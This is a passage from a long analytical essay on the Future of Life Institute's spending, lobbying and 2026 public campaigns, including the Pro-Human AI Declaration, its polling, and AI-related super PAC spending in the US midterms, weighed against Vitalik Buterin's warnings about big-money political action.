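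The law also limits how much FLI can spend on lobbying in total before it owes tax on the excess. Under the rules FLI has chosen, a charity's allowance rises with its spending, up to a maximum of $1 million a year, of which at most $250,000 can go to grassroots lobbying. FLI's allowance had already reached the maximum in 2024, so its much larger budget in 2025 did not raise it. If FLI stayed within the limits, its declared lobbying was at most about 2% of its 2025 spending. The audit does not list lobbying separately, so the actual figure will have to come from FLI's tax return.

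Federal lobbying disclosures cover even less of FLI's spending. They total about $450,000 through March 2026, all for work by the law firm Dentons, according to Congress.wiki's *Future of Life Institute*. FLI paid Dentons $439,130 in 2024 alone for "strategic and lobbying consulting" but reported only $277,827 in lobbying fees that year, presumably because Dentons also gave advice that the law does not treat as lobbying.

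In Europe, FLI declared $36,665 of lobbying on its 2024 return and another $1.57 million of policy work. It is listed in the EU's Transparency Register, which covers a wider range of efforts to influence policy than American tax law does, and the German parliament's lobby register includes its accounts. Sums declared under these different rules should not be added together. In 2021, FLI also paid another group, The Future Society, $120,000 for "advocacy around the EU AI Act". A grant like this can pay for political work without appearing as FLI's own lobbying.

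A fairer measure of political work would include public outreach and policy research. In its 2024 return, FLI reported spending $3.9 million on education and outreach and $3.0 million on policy research and advocacy. Together these made up 40% of its spending that year, compared with 2% for declared lobbying. The nearest equivalent for 2025 is the $17.6 million FLI spent on programmes other than grants, or 38% of the total, though this includes some technical work. Adding the grants that paid for advocacy could raise the share well above half.

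The phrase "war chest" is therefore partly right. Tegmark, Aguirre and their fellow directors can spend a large reserve without asking outside donors, and FLI spends a good deal of it on shaping opinion and policy. But the reserve is much smaller than $1 billion, FLI also uses it for other things, and charity law bars FLI from spending most of it on lobbying or any of it on election campaigns.

The main unknown is how much FLI's related organisations spend on politics. According to the 2025 audit, Aguirre sits on the boards of seven other nonprofits, including Lightcone, FLF, bodies for Europe and Asia, and Future of Life Action and Research. FLI shares some costs with them, but the audit covers only FLI, so the group's current political spending cannot be calculated from FLI's accounts. Lightcone reported no lobbying in 2022. An organisation with a different tax status could lobby without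 the $1 million cap.

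## The institute's move from research grants to public campaigns

FLI's accounts show that it spent more of its money on publicity, but the dates of its projects are better evidence of the change of method that Buterin complained about. FLI had been campaigning on political questions since 2015, before Buterin gave it the tokens in May 2021. He believed that its "internal pivot" came after his gift. FLI did later change whom it tried to persuade and how much it asked for.

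### Before the gift

FLI's first large project was funding research. After a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, it published an open letter on research priorities for AI. That July it divided about $7 million, most of it from Musk, among 37 of nearly 300 applicants. Most of the recipients were academics studying technical questions, such as how a machine could learn what people want by watching them. The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to the philosopher Nick Bostrom at Oxford for a centre on AI policy. In 2018 a second round gave about $2 million to ten more projects.

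In the same month as the first grants, FLI released a letter asking for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed it. FLI's archive of early open letters also includes one from economists with specific policy suggestions for the digital economy. In 2017 FLI helped make *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of tiny drones murder students and politicians, and millions of people watched it online. The film was political campaigning, since it aimed to win a treaty by frightening the public, and it came out more than three years before Buterin's gift.

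FLI also sought support from lawmakers. In 2017 it held a conference at Asilomar, California, that produced 23 principles for AI, and in August 2018 the state's legislature endorsed them. Kumar (2018), in *FLI August, 2018 Newsletter*, called this "legislation", but it was a resolution, which states the legislature's opinion and is not binding.

FLI began lobbying the federal government around the time of the gift, and possibly before it. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Future of Life Institute* lists the bills that FLI's lobbyists named in their disclosures. The earliest is a spending act that became law in December 2020. However, a lobbyist can name an act in a filing made after it becomes law, and naming it doesn't prove that the client supported it. Several of the others are annual budget bills for the Commerce Department, which contains the agency that writes US technical standards for AI.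 FLI was probably asking for more money for that agency, a modest request compared with what came later.

Before 2021, FLI spent most of its money on research, but it was known in large part for its political work. Anyone who looked it up before donating would have found the weapons campaign within minutes.

### From the gift to the superintelligence statement

In July 2021, about two months after the tokens arrived, FLI announced a $25 million grants programme for reducing existential risk. It named its new AI safety fellowships, for PhD students and postdoctoral researchers, after Buterin. The $25 million matches the top of the range he says he expected the gift to raise. If SHIB had sold for that much, the programme would have used up the whole donation, and he might have had little to object to.

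FLI was already trying to influence the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021 as a kind of product-safety law. The duties it imposed depended on a system's purpose, such as screening job applicants, so the first draft largely missed general-purpose models like those behind chatbots. FLI argued that the developers of these models should have duties too, because a small firm that builds on somebody else's model cannot easily inspect or repair it. NEWS.am, relaying a report by Politico, wrote that FLI had influenced some of the act's most controversial parts and that Google and Microsoft had been on the losing side. Some people in Brussels worried that FLI drew attention away from pressing threats and towards unlikely ones, but most agreed that it was effective.

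The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. It imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers who publish their weights under a free licence are exempt from some documentation requirements unless their model falls in the stricter category. The act, FLI's biggest legislative success, therefore did not lead to the ban on open models that Buterin described as the next demand.

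On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, FLI published the open letter it is now best known for. FLI asked every laboratory to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Musk, but no major laboratory stopped.

In 2024, FLI supported California's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to test whether they could help cause a catastrophe and to be able to shut them down. Opponents objected that nobody can shut down a model that strangers have downloaded, and the bill's sponsor narrowed the shutdown requirement to copies under the developer's control. The governor still vetoed the bill. FLI also defended the right of states to pass such laws. In an April 2025 talk, *The White House AI Action Plan*,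 FLI's policy director, Brakel (2025), accused large AI companies of pushing for federal preemption, a national law that overrides state ones. He compared their tactics to those of the tobacco industry and urged AI researchers to hold the companies to their public statements about safety.

FLI expanded its demands again in October 2025 with a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, AI that would outdo people at essentially all mental work. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that such a system could be built safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supported building it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatories. FLI had asked for a six-month pause in its 2023 letter, whereas the prohibition had no end date and its conditions might never be met.

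The Future of Life Institute (FLI) kept paying for research throughout its move to public campaigns, and grants were still its largest expense in 2025. Its home page advertises the technical fellowships that began in 2021 and one on US–China AI governance that it added in 2024. The institute also publishes the AI Safety Index, in which outside experts grade nine companies in six areas. The index is research, but it also puts pressure on companies, since those with poor grades can expect reporters to ask about them.

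Buterin is right that FLI made a large change by moving campaigning to the centre of its public work. But FLI was already involved in politics before it got rich, although the word "pivot" suggests otherwise. Other groups in the field were also turning to the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes how donors worried about AI spent a decade and hundreds of millions of dollars on persuading elite institutions, and how groups in the movement have since turned to YouTube and TikTok. FLI runs a "digital media accelerator", which had funded 30 projects since its launch in 2025. The accelerator's application form mentioned plans to spend $100,000 a month.

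### Protect What's Human

On 9 February 2026, FLI appealed directly to voters by launching Protect What's Human, a nationwide AI regulation campaign that could spend up to $8 million (Hardin, 2026, *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*). The campaign started in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, and FLI initially put a six- to seven-figure sum into each state.

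Hardin said that several of these states were considering new AI laws. All five were also due to elect a senator in November, and Hardin complained that ordinary Americans' views were missing from the "2026 election conversation". As a charity, FLI could not tell anyone how to vote, but it could make AI harder for candidates to avoid.

The campaign relied on video advertisements, which FLI aired first in the five states, and on a website that collects email addresses and asks visitors to take action. *'Protect what's human': Activists in $8m advertising blitz against AI*, Combs's article in The National, describes two of the 60-second films. In one, a narrator asks whether the next generation will have the friends, teachers and first dates that shaped their parents, and says that machines cannot raise children. The other praises the hands that "built America" and ends with the slogan "Protect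 what's human, regulate AI." Megan Garcia, who sued Google and the chatbot company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son's suicide and later settled, endorsed the campaign and spoke for parents in FLI's announcement.

The demand was broad, like the slogan. FLI asked for "common-sense safety standards" like those for other industries, at both the state and federal levels, and Hardin did not name a bill. A demand this general is hard for people to disagree with or for a senator to satisfy or refuse.

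As Combs described them, neither film mentions superintelligence or human extinction, the danger that FLI was founded to reduce. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk last among its worries about AI, behind jobs and human relationships. Advertisers therefore have a practical reason to start with those other worries. But when voters join a movement because of chatbots and factory jobs, that does not mean they agree to stop developing a technology worldwide, and FLI would be wrong to count them as if they did.

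### How the coalition made its declaration

While FLI prepared the advertisements, it was also assembling allies. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), an article from The Verge reposted by the Institute for Family Studies, describes about 90 political, religious and community leaders gathering at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans. None of them knew who else was coming until they entered the room. The group included church leaders, conservative academics, union officials and people who had drafted Bernie Sanders to run for president. The Verge put the meeting in early January, but FLI's own documents date it to 26–28 January.

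Aguirre opened the meeting. He told the guests that 95% of both Democrats and Republicans want AI to be regulated, according to the G20 Interfaith Forum's *Keep the Future Human*. The guests ratified the principles. FLI wrote the preamble itself, as it acknowledges on its conference website, *Keep The Future Human* (2026).

The coalition published the resulting 33 principles on 4 March. AFP's report on the launch, *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026), incorrectly gives the number as 34.

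| Part | Principles | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeping Humans in Charge | 7 | An off-switch for powerful systems; no superintelligence for now |
| Avoiding Concentration of Power | 6 | No AI monopolies; no bailouts for AI companies |
| Protecting the Human Experience | 7 | Safety tests for chatbots before release; labels on AI-made content |
| Human Agency and Liberty | 6 | No legal personhood for AI; a right to delete one's data from training sets |
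| Responsibility and Accountability for AI Companies | 7 | Liability for defects; criminal penalties for some executives |

By December 2026, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) listed 908 people and 313 organisations as signatories on its website. Some represent many other people, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the president of the National Association of Evangelicals. The number of organisations is less meaningful because anyone can apply through an online form. An earlier list includes a travel blog, a sports photography site, several groups that appear twice and an organisation called "Self". It also includes a Beijing law firm, one of very few signs of the Chinese support that Buterin praised.

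Signing Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) commits people only to "the spirit" of its principles, according to a sentence in the January PDF. The sentence appears beneath the preamble, which carries FLI's signature alone. The website version omits both the sentence and the signature. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the technology arm of the main US union federation, insisted on the distinction in an attached statement that supported the spirit of the principles and added eight demands of its own, including stronger collective bargaining and a voice for workers in AI research. It also warned against conceding that the adoption of AI is inevitable.

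The Project Liberty Institute, which works on technology policy, signed but said publicly that the provisions on liability and on keeping AI markets competitive "will need elaboration" before they could become policy. One liability principle would make developers liable for inadequate safety controls, and another would expose executives to criminal prosecution, and possibly prison, for catastrophic harm. Neither defines an adequate control or specifies how much blame belongs to a person who removed it.

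The clause on superintelligence repeats the October 2025 statement almost word for word. Its most surprising supporter is Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and later led AI at Microsoft, where he set up a superintelligence team in November 2025. He has said he wants a limited, controllable kind of superintelligence, so he may think the clause permits his work. If both he and a campaigner who wants every such project closed can sign, the clause leaves their disagreement unresolved until somebody writes a law.

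The principle against AI personhood would deny legal personhood to AI systems and also forbid anyone to design a system that deserves it. The design ban implies that a system could deserve personhood, yet the principle would still deny personhood to such a system if somebody built one.

### What the poll can show

FLI released polling with the declaration. Its *New Poll* (2026) describes an online survey of 1,004 likely voters on 19 and 20 February, three weeks after New Orleans. In the central question, respondents chose between two visions of AI. In the first, AI serves people without replacing them, humans stay in charge, nobody concentrates power, children and privacy are protected, and companies answer for harm. In the second, AI moves fast, government avoids heavy rules, safety comes mainly from engineering and real-world testing, and markets decide what works. Respondents preferred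 the first by 80% to 10%, and those who had voted for Donald Trump preferred it by 73% to 14%.

In other pairs, on narrower subjects, voters preferred human control to more independence for AI by 77% to 11%, and legal responsibility for AI companies to lighter accountability by 72% to 15%. The closest result was 69% to 16%, in favor of preventing monopolies and sharing the benefits of AI rather than accepting concentration as natural.

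Sampling error is a small problem here. For a simple random sample of n people, the 95% margin of error on a result near 50% is

1.96 × √(0.25/n)

which comes to 3.1 points for 1,004 people. FLI reported 4.7 points, presumably because it had to weight some respondents heavily to make the sample resemble the electorate. Solving for n with 4.7 points gives about 435, so the poll is roughly as precise as a random sample of 435 people would be. Trump voters were about half of the weighted sample, and for them alone the margin would be nearly 7 points. A lead of 59 points survives that easily.

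The wording matters much more. Each vision combines several policies, so a voter who cares only about protecting children has to accept the antitrust policy too. The first vision includes nearly everything people like about regulation and none of its drawbacks. The second leaves out what a defender of fast development would mention first, such as new medicines or competition with China. A pollster working for the AI companies could write a pair of visions that reversed the result, or at least made it much closer.

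FLI also asked people whether they agreed with individual principles. This removes the bundling but adds a different bias, since many respondents tend to agree with whatever a pollster reads to them. The prohibition on superintelligence drew 69% agreement and 9% disagreement. The other 22% took neither side, which seems sensible for a technology most people have never had to think about.

The results show that an appeal to speed and light regulation is unpopular in both parties, and that a politician who relies on it is taking a risk. They cannot show that voters would support a particular law after opponents had attacked it, or that voters care enough to change their vote. FLI was also careless in reporting its numbers. In its press release, Hardin called a principle about children, with 77% agreement, the second most popular, although the full results give 83% for off-switches and 85% for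 the authority to override AI systems.

### The rest of 2026

Five days after the declaration and four days before Buterin's post, FLI announced a partnership with the state of Florida. Ron DeSantis, the state's Republican governor, had told state agencies to work with FLI. The partnership went beyond funding research, as FLI and the agencies were to produce training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions.

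The largest event of the year was the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September. FLI put attendance at more than 650, while *“Hit the brakes”: Sanders and Bannon unite on AI* (Stan, 2026) cited a New York Times estimate of several hundred. Sanders asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with China's president, Xi Jinping, that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Steve Bannon, who had worked in Trump's first White House, spoke next. He wanted Trump to act without waiting for Congress. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reported that he also wanted the United States to "quarantine" its AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party, starting with chips.

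The two men agreed that AI companies have too much power but disagreed about how to deal with other countries. Six months after Buterin praised the declaration for its international reach, one of its most famous signatories used FLI's stage to call for cutting China off. A coalition this broad runs that risk, and FLI cannot control what its guests say. But a government acting on the Assembly's message would have to choose between the treaty and isolating China.

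Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill that month to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. It has not become law. The proposed ban matches FLI's position, though neither Curi nor Stan reported that FLI had endorsed the bill. Evidence of endorsement is similarly limited for other legislation in 2026. FLI's June newsletter praised an Illinois act as "America's strongest AI safety bill", and its April issue covered a proposed moratorium on data centres without taking a side in the headline. FLI also filed a brief in the New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI.

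FLI also continued its international work. When world leaders at the United Nations called in September for restraint in the race to superintelligence, FLI welcomed the call and asked for practical solutions (Aguirre, 2026, *Statement*). It was also still pursuing the aim of its 2015 letter, and co-sponsored a forum in New York with six governments at which ministers urged states to begin negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons.

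After the midterm elections, FLI's head of US policy said in *Statement* that "the pro-human movement is winning" and that voters had rebuked candidates who took money from Silicon Valley (Kleinman, 2026). He cited no races and no polling. Voters choose senators for many reasons, and showing that AI was the deciding issue in any of these contests would require evidence about individual voters, which he didn't offer.

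Some of the political work may run through related organisations. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, lists Future of Life Action and Research as FLI's 501(c)(4) affiliate, a tax status that allows unlimited lobbying. The site's automated check marked that claim unverifiable. FLI presents the advertisements, the declaration and the Assembly as its own projects, so the affiliate's role in them, if any, is unclear. Aguirre also co-founded the Pro-Human AI Coalition, a separate alliance of more than 50 organisations that coordinates policy, tests campaign messages and wants to design AI systems that are "safe, open, and fair".

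### The declaration and Buterin's reading of it

Buterin liked the declaration for its breadth, and parts of it address his fears. One principle is that AI monopolies must be avoided. Another requires democratic support for decisions about AI's role in work and civic life, and rules out "unilateral corporate or government decree". A third would forbid anything that irreversibly limits humanity's control over its future. Someone who signed these principles in good faith could not support a single company taking over the world, even one they considered good.

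The text is harsher towards opponents than his praise suggests. In the preamble, FLI accused "an influential fringe" of wanting to alter or replace humanity, and the January PDF links to a blog post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apparently as an example. The campaign group Ekō turned the text into a mass petition and went further. Ekō's version, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), opens by accusing billionaires like Musk and Altman of racing to conquer AI "at all costs".

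FLI's principles have also become stricter. At Asilomar in 2017, researchers, some of them from leading companies, agreed that AI systems able to improve or copy themselves should be subject to strict safety measures. The 2026 declaration prohibits building any system that can copy itself or improve itself autonomously.

The ban on superintelligence fits least well with Buterin's views. Someone would have to enforce it in every country that could train such a system, probably through compute governance, and the proposal does not specify who. It has no exemption for armies or intelligence agencies, though Buterin says governments usually give themselves one.

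The declaration does not mention open-weight models. Its off-switch principle requires only that human operators be able to shut a system down, which anyone running a downloaded copy can do. Its principle of independent oversight is harder to reconcile with open release. For highly autonomous systems that are not obviously controllable, the coalition wants an independent body with real authority to "prohibit, and override", but no such body could override thousands of private copies. A regulator who took that principle literally would have to stop the developer from publishing the weights. The declaration does not tell regulators to read it that way, but it has no provision to protect developers if they do.

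## The warning about large political campaigns

In his March post, quoted by Bitcoinist, Buterin warned that "large-scale coordinated political action with big money pools" can easily produce results nobody wanted, provoke a backlash, and solve problems in an authoritarian and fragile way, "even if it was not intended that way". With that last clause, he avoided accusing FLI of wanting these outcomes. A campaign can have one of these effects without the others, so each prediction needs its own evidence.

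Large political campaigns are likely to have unintended outcomes because they can draw attention to a problem much more easily than they can control the resulting law. Legislators write the text, opposing lobbyists get it amended, and an agency decides how to enforce it. A gap between what the campaigners asked for and what they got would be evidence of this.

A backlash can start with voters who resent being sold something by rich strangers. The other side can then use the spending as an argument, and a candidate would gain support after being attacked. A backlash can also start with opponents who would have stayed quiet but feel threatened and begin raising their own money, in which case donations to them would rise.

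The worry about authoritarian and fragile solutions is that frightened people want something stopped, and the quickest way to stop it is to give an official the power to do so. The solution is authoritarian if the official has wide discretion that nobody can check. It is fragile if it depends on one thing, such as a safeguard that users can remove or the opinion of a single president. Governments can adopt such measures without any campaign, so a bad law supports Buterin's warning only if a campaign helped to produce it.

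### The argument against staying out

According to Buterin, FLI turned to politics because it thought AGI was near and the AI companies' lobbying needed to be countered. FLI staff had made much the same case in public, Brakel in his talk on federal preemption and Hardin when announcing the advertising campaign.

Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, gave a blunter warning in February 2026, when it announced a large donation to a political group. The company said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" and warned that "vast resources have flowed to political organizations" that oppose more regulation (WYSU, 2026).

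A toy model shows when this argument is strong. Let a and b be the support that safety campaigners and the AI industry would each have if nobody spent anything, and let x and y be what each side spends, in the same units. Suppose the campaigners' chance of winning a vote is

(a + x) / (a + x + b + y)

With a = b = 10, the campaigners have a 50% chance if neither side spends or both spend 20. If only the industry spends 20, their chance falls to 10/40, or 25%. Each side therefore has a reason to spend, although both would save money by agreeing not to. With a = b = 100, the same spending by the industry alone lowers the campaigners' chance only to 100/220, or about 45%.

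A side that stays out therefore loses a lot when people have no settled views and fairly little when they do. The formula leaves out the backlash Buterin warned about, which would make some of a side's spending hurt that side. Groups on both sides of the AI debate spent heavily in the 2026 midterm elections, which provided evidence on both points.

### Who raised the money

Most of this money went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. FLI did not run either of the two large super PAC networks.

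The bigger network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025. *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funded it, and that it announced itself as a $100 million project. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the firm's founders, gave $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The network wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws.

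Public First launched a few months later to oppose it. Former members of Congress Chris Stewart, a Republican, and Brad Carson, a Democrat, founded its central organisation, the nonprofit Public First Action. The nonprofit has ties to three super PACs, one for each party and one for both.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total raised, by its own account | Over $140 million by April 2026 | Over $80 million by June 2026 |
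| Largest donations reported | $25 million each from Andreessen and Horowitz | $40 million from Anthropic, barred from use in elections |
| Super PAC cash at the end of June | $31.5 million, after passing $20 million to affiliates | About $2.1 million |

The fundraising totals come from two Axios articles, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) and *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The cash figures come from federal filings. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) used those filings to conclude that safety groups were far behind the industry. That comparison probably overstates the gap, because super PACs must report their cash to the election regulator, while a nonprofit like Public First Action does not have to report its reserves in the same way.

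Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February and another $20 million in July. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) described the first donation in its headline as money for candidates. In the July announcement, Anthropic (2026) wrote that both donations were for public education and policy work and that neither could be used to influence any candidate's election. This restriction may make less difference than it seems, because a nonprofit that receives $20 million for education can spend its unrestricted money on elections instead. Public First Action passed nearly $10 million to its Democratic super PAC between April and June.

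Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own money without that restriction, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave the bipartisan super PAC more than $2 million.

FLI is a separate organisation with different backers. It refuses donations from Anthropic, and as a charity it is not allowed to support or oppose candidates. Public First Action does not publish a list of its donors, but FLI is not among those that Axios, Stan and other reporters have named. FLI's Protect What's Human advertising campaign had a total budget of up to $8 million, about 6% of what Leading the Future said it had raised by April.

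The two networks also disagree less than their rivalry suggests. According to an article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office, both accept some guardrails and want to protect children online. They mainly disagree over whether a federal standard should replace state laws, and even there their positions are not completely opposed. Neither has centred its campaign on FLI's demand to prohibit superintelligence.

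### The Bores primary

The networks' most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. One candidate, state assembly member Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. Stan reported that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) put the combined figure a little lower, at $21.3 million of the $50.7 million the two networks spent on all primaries.

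Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another state assembly member. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on new data centres. The networks had spent more than $20 million on a race between two supporters of the act.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. He credited the backlash against its attacks with bringing Bores within a few thousand votes of the seat. Calvin is a partisan source, since Encode campaigns for AI regulation and has received money from FLI. Public First's $15 million also makes the effect of the backlash hard to isolate. Bores might have risen because voters disliked the attacks, because his allies bought him a lot of advertising,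 or because the fight brought him press coverage.

There is better evidence that Leading the Future's spending provoked a backlash among donors and helped its opponents raise money. On 30 June, a week after the primary, Public First Action said it had raised $20 million of its $80 million in the previous ten days. Its organisers attributed the surge to anger at industry spending against candidates who favour regulation. They had an interest in saying so, but the timing fits, and Anthropic had not added to its first donation by then.

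The spending had also made AI a bigger election issue. Bores said afterwards that it "really served to elevate the issue of AI" (Sledge's article, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026). This is a good example of an unintended outcome, because a network that wants light regulation gains little from voters thinking about AI. Some of the network's advertising seems designed to prevent that. Before the March primary in Texas, its Republican arm paid about $372,000 to air an advertisement for Chris Gober, a congressional candidate who went on to win his primary. The Texas Tribune (2026) found no explicit mention of AI in the advertisement, only a line about investing in technology to "defeat China".

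These examples support Buterin's description of how big political money misfires, but the money in them came from the AI industry. FLI could reasonably reply that a campaign for something voters want is less likely to annoy them. The 2026 results do not refute that. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who had defied White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, won his race for the state senate after attacking AI super PACs by name. But in the same state, a congressman beat a challenger who had tried to make the congressman's position on a huge data centre a central issue, so hostility to the industry did not guarantee success.

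### The November results

After the Bores race, the networks became cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future eventually spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) explains the appeal of this approach, which she calls "back the winners" and which the cryptocurrency industry used first. A group gives fairly small sums to candidates who would win anyway, earns some gratitude, and can then advertise a high success rate.

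AI money did badly in the races that were in doubt. The table lists those for which *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives an amount and a result. Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative group that promotes AI, and Guardrails Alliance is a group of workers and activists who want stricter rules.

| Race | AI money | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| South Carolina Senate | Nearly $4.1 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
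| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Rogers lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Collins lost |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) | Hinson lost |
| Kansas Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | Marshall lost |
| Alabama 2nd district | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Marques lost |
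| North Carolina 1st district | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary; Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado 8th district | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First, $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in the primary | Ricketts won |

The industry spent more on the South Carolina race than on any other competitive race in November. Stan put the total at $4.8 million, all from super PACs linked to Leading the Future. The winner, Democrat Annie Andrews, had nicknamed her opponent "Data Center Darline".

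The candidates' parties explain nearly all of the results in the table, so it is weak evidence of what the public thinks about AI. Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), and the Republican lost in eight of the nine races. Public First won in Colorado, where it opposed a Republican, and lost in Alabama, where it had backed one. Other rich donors also lost. Elon Musk's candidate lost in Texas, and the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races (Gioino, 2026, *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics*).

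White's totals also need careful interpretation because they combine crypto and AI spending. She found that groups from the two industries had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of competitive races and $28.3 million on the winning side. The crypto industry spent more than $64 million of the losing money trying to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate. AI groups accounted for $79 million of the $250 million that the two industries spent on the elections.

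Republicans backed by a pro-AI group lost Senate races in Iowa, Maine and Michigan, three of the five states where FLI started its advertising. The losses are weak evidence that the advertising worked, because Democrats also won in Ohio, Texas and Kansas, which were not among those five.

The ballot measures on data centres are better evidence of what voters thought about AI, because each covered one subject and had no party label. Voters rejected the centres in 40 of 41 measures, according to Stan. People may object to a data centre's noise or its use of water and electricity without having any opinion about superintelligence. But the results suggest that many voters already had firm views, which means a large value of a in the toy model, and that industry money could sway fewer voters than its donors expected.

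### Whether the money was wasted

Adrien Ecoffet, a researcher at OpenAI, complained that such political money was wasted. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Fortune (2026) had reached a similar conclusion in June, after 35 elections and more than $50 million in spending. But Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told the magazine it was too early to call any of the strategies a complete success or failure.

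Carson answered doubts about Public First's usefulness by saying that no elected official would now "stand alone" in backing AI safeguards. On this view, Public First could succeed even if Bores lost, as long as other legislators saw that if Leading the Future attacked them, Public First might spend even more to defend them, as it had for Bores. Leading the Future could make the same argument about its spending in safe seats, where it was buying goodwill and never expected to change the result.

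Both defences are hard to test before the new Congress votes on AI. The better objection to the spending is that the money could have paid for other work. Public First's $15 million for Bores is more than twice what FLI gave out in its first round of research grants, and a third of FLI's total spending in 2025. Bores lost the election, though the donors did gain publicity, some of which Leading the Future was already paying for.

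The results also weaken FLI's case for spending large sums on politics. If voters did rebuke candidates who took money from Silicon Valley, as FLI's head of US policy said, the industry's election spending was much less effective than people had feared, and FLI has less need to counter it. FLI can answer that companies do much of their lobbying in private, on details that voters never hear about. That is plausible, and election results are little evidence either way. But that is a reason to hire experts who understand legislation, and mass advertising would do little to help them.

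Much of the industry's money is also difficult to trace. If Leading the Future received the $140 million it announced and had just over $20 million left in November, it paid out about $120 million. That is at least $40 million more than all AI super PACs combined spent on House and Senate races. Some of the difference went to state politics, including a group backing a candidate for governor of Florida, and some of the announced money may have been pledged but not yet received. Sledge also reported that the network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, a practice that a watchdog alleges breaks disclosure rules.

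### The exemption for national security

Buterin's complaint that governments exempt their own security agencies applies no matter who pays for the campaign. MEXC reported that he cited pandemic leaks from government programmes as his example of the danger from these agencies. If he meant the theory that Covid came from a laboratory, the example is disputed, but his point doesn't depend on it. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people.

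That accident also complicates his argument. The Soviet Union had joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons with no exemption for armies, but it ran a secret weapons programme anyway. The treaty had no inspectors who could have found it. Removing the exemption from a law therefore achieves little unless somebody can check what the security agencies are doing, and they are the hardest part of a government for outsiders to inspect.

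Buterin's claim that exemptions are normal is well supported. The EU's AI Act, the law FLI influenced most, exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. FLI was not responsible for this, since the Commission's first draft already left out military systems and the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states.

His argument is weaker if he means that an exemption makes a law worthless. Safety rules for nuclear power stations do not cover warheads, but they still make power stations safer. An exemption does serious damage when the exempt body causes a large share of the danger, or when the law shifts dangerous work to that body. In AI, private companies train the most capable models, and armed forces mostly buy from them. A rule about how a company trains and tests a model can improve the version an army later receives, even if the law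 does not cover the army.

However, it will not control how the army uses the model, and a company that tries to do so may end up in a dispute with its government. Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, though no law required the company to set these limits. MEXC's *Can ‘AI safety’ be used as a global dominance tool?* (2026) mentions the refusal while discussing Buterin's fear that AI safety will come to mean "our company/our country deserves to run the world".

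### Three American measures

In 2026 the Trump administration took two steps towards controlling advanced AI, and members of Congress proposed a third. The three differ greatly in form, which makes them useful for testing Buterin's warning. There is no good reason to credit or blame FLI for any of them.

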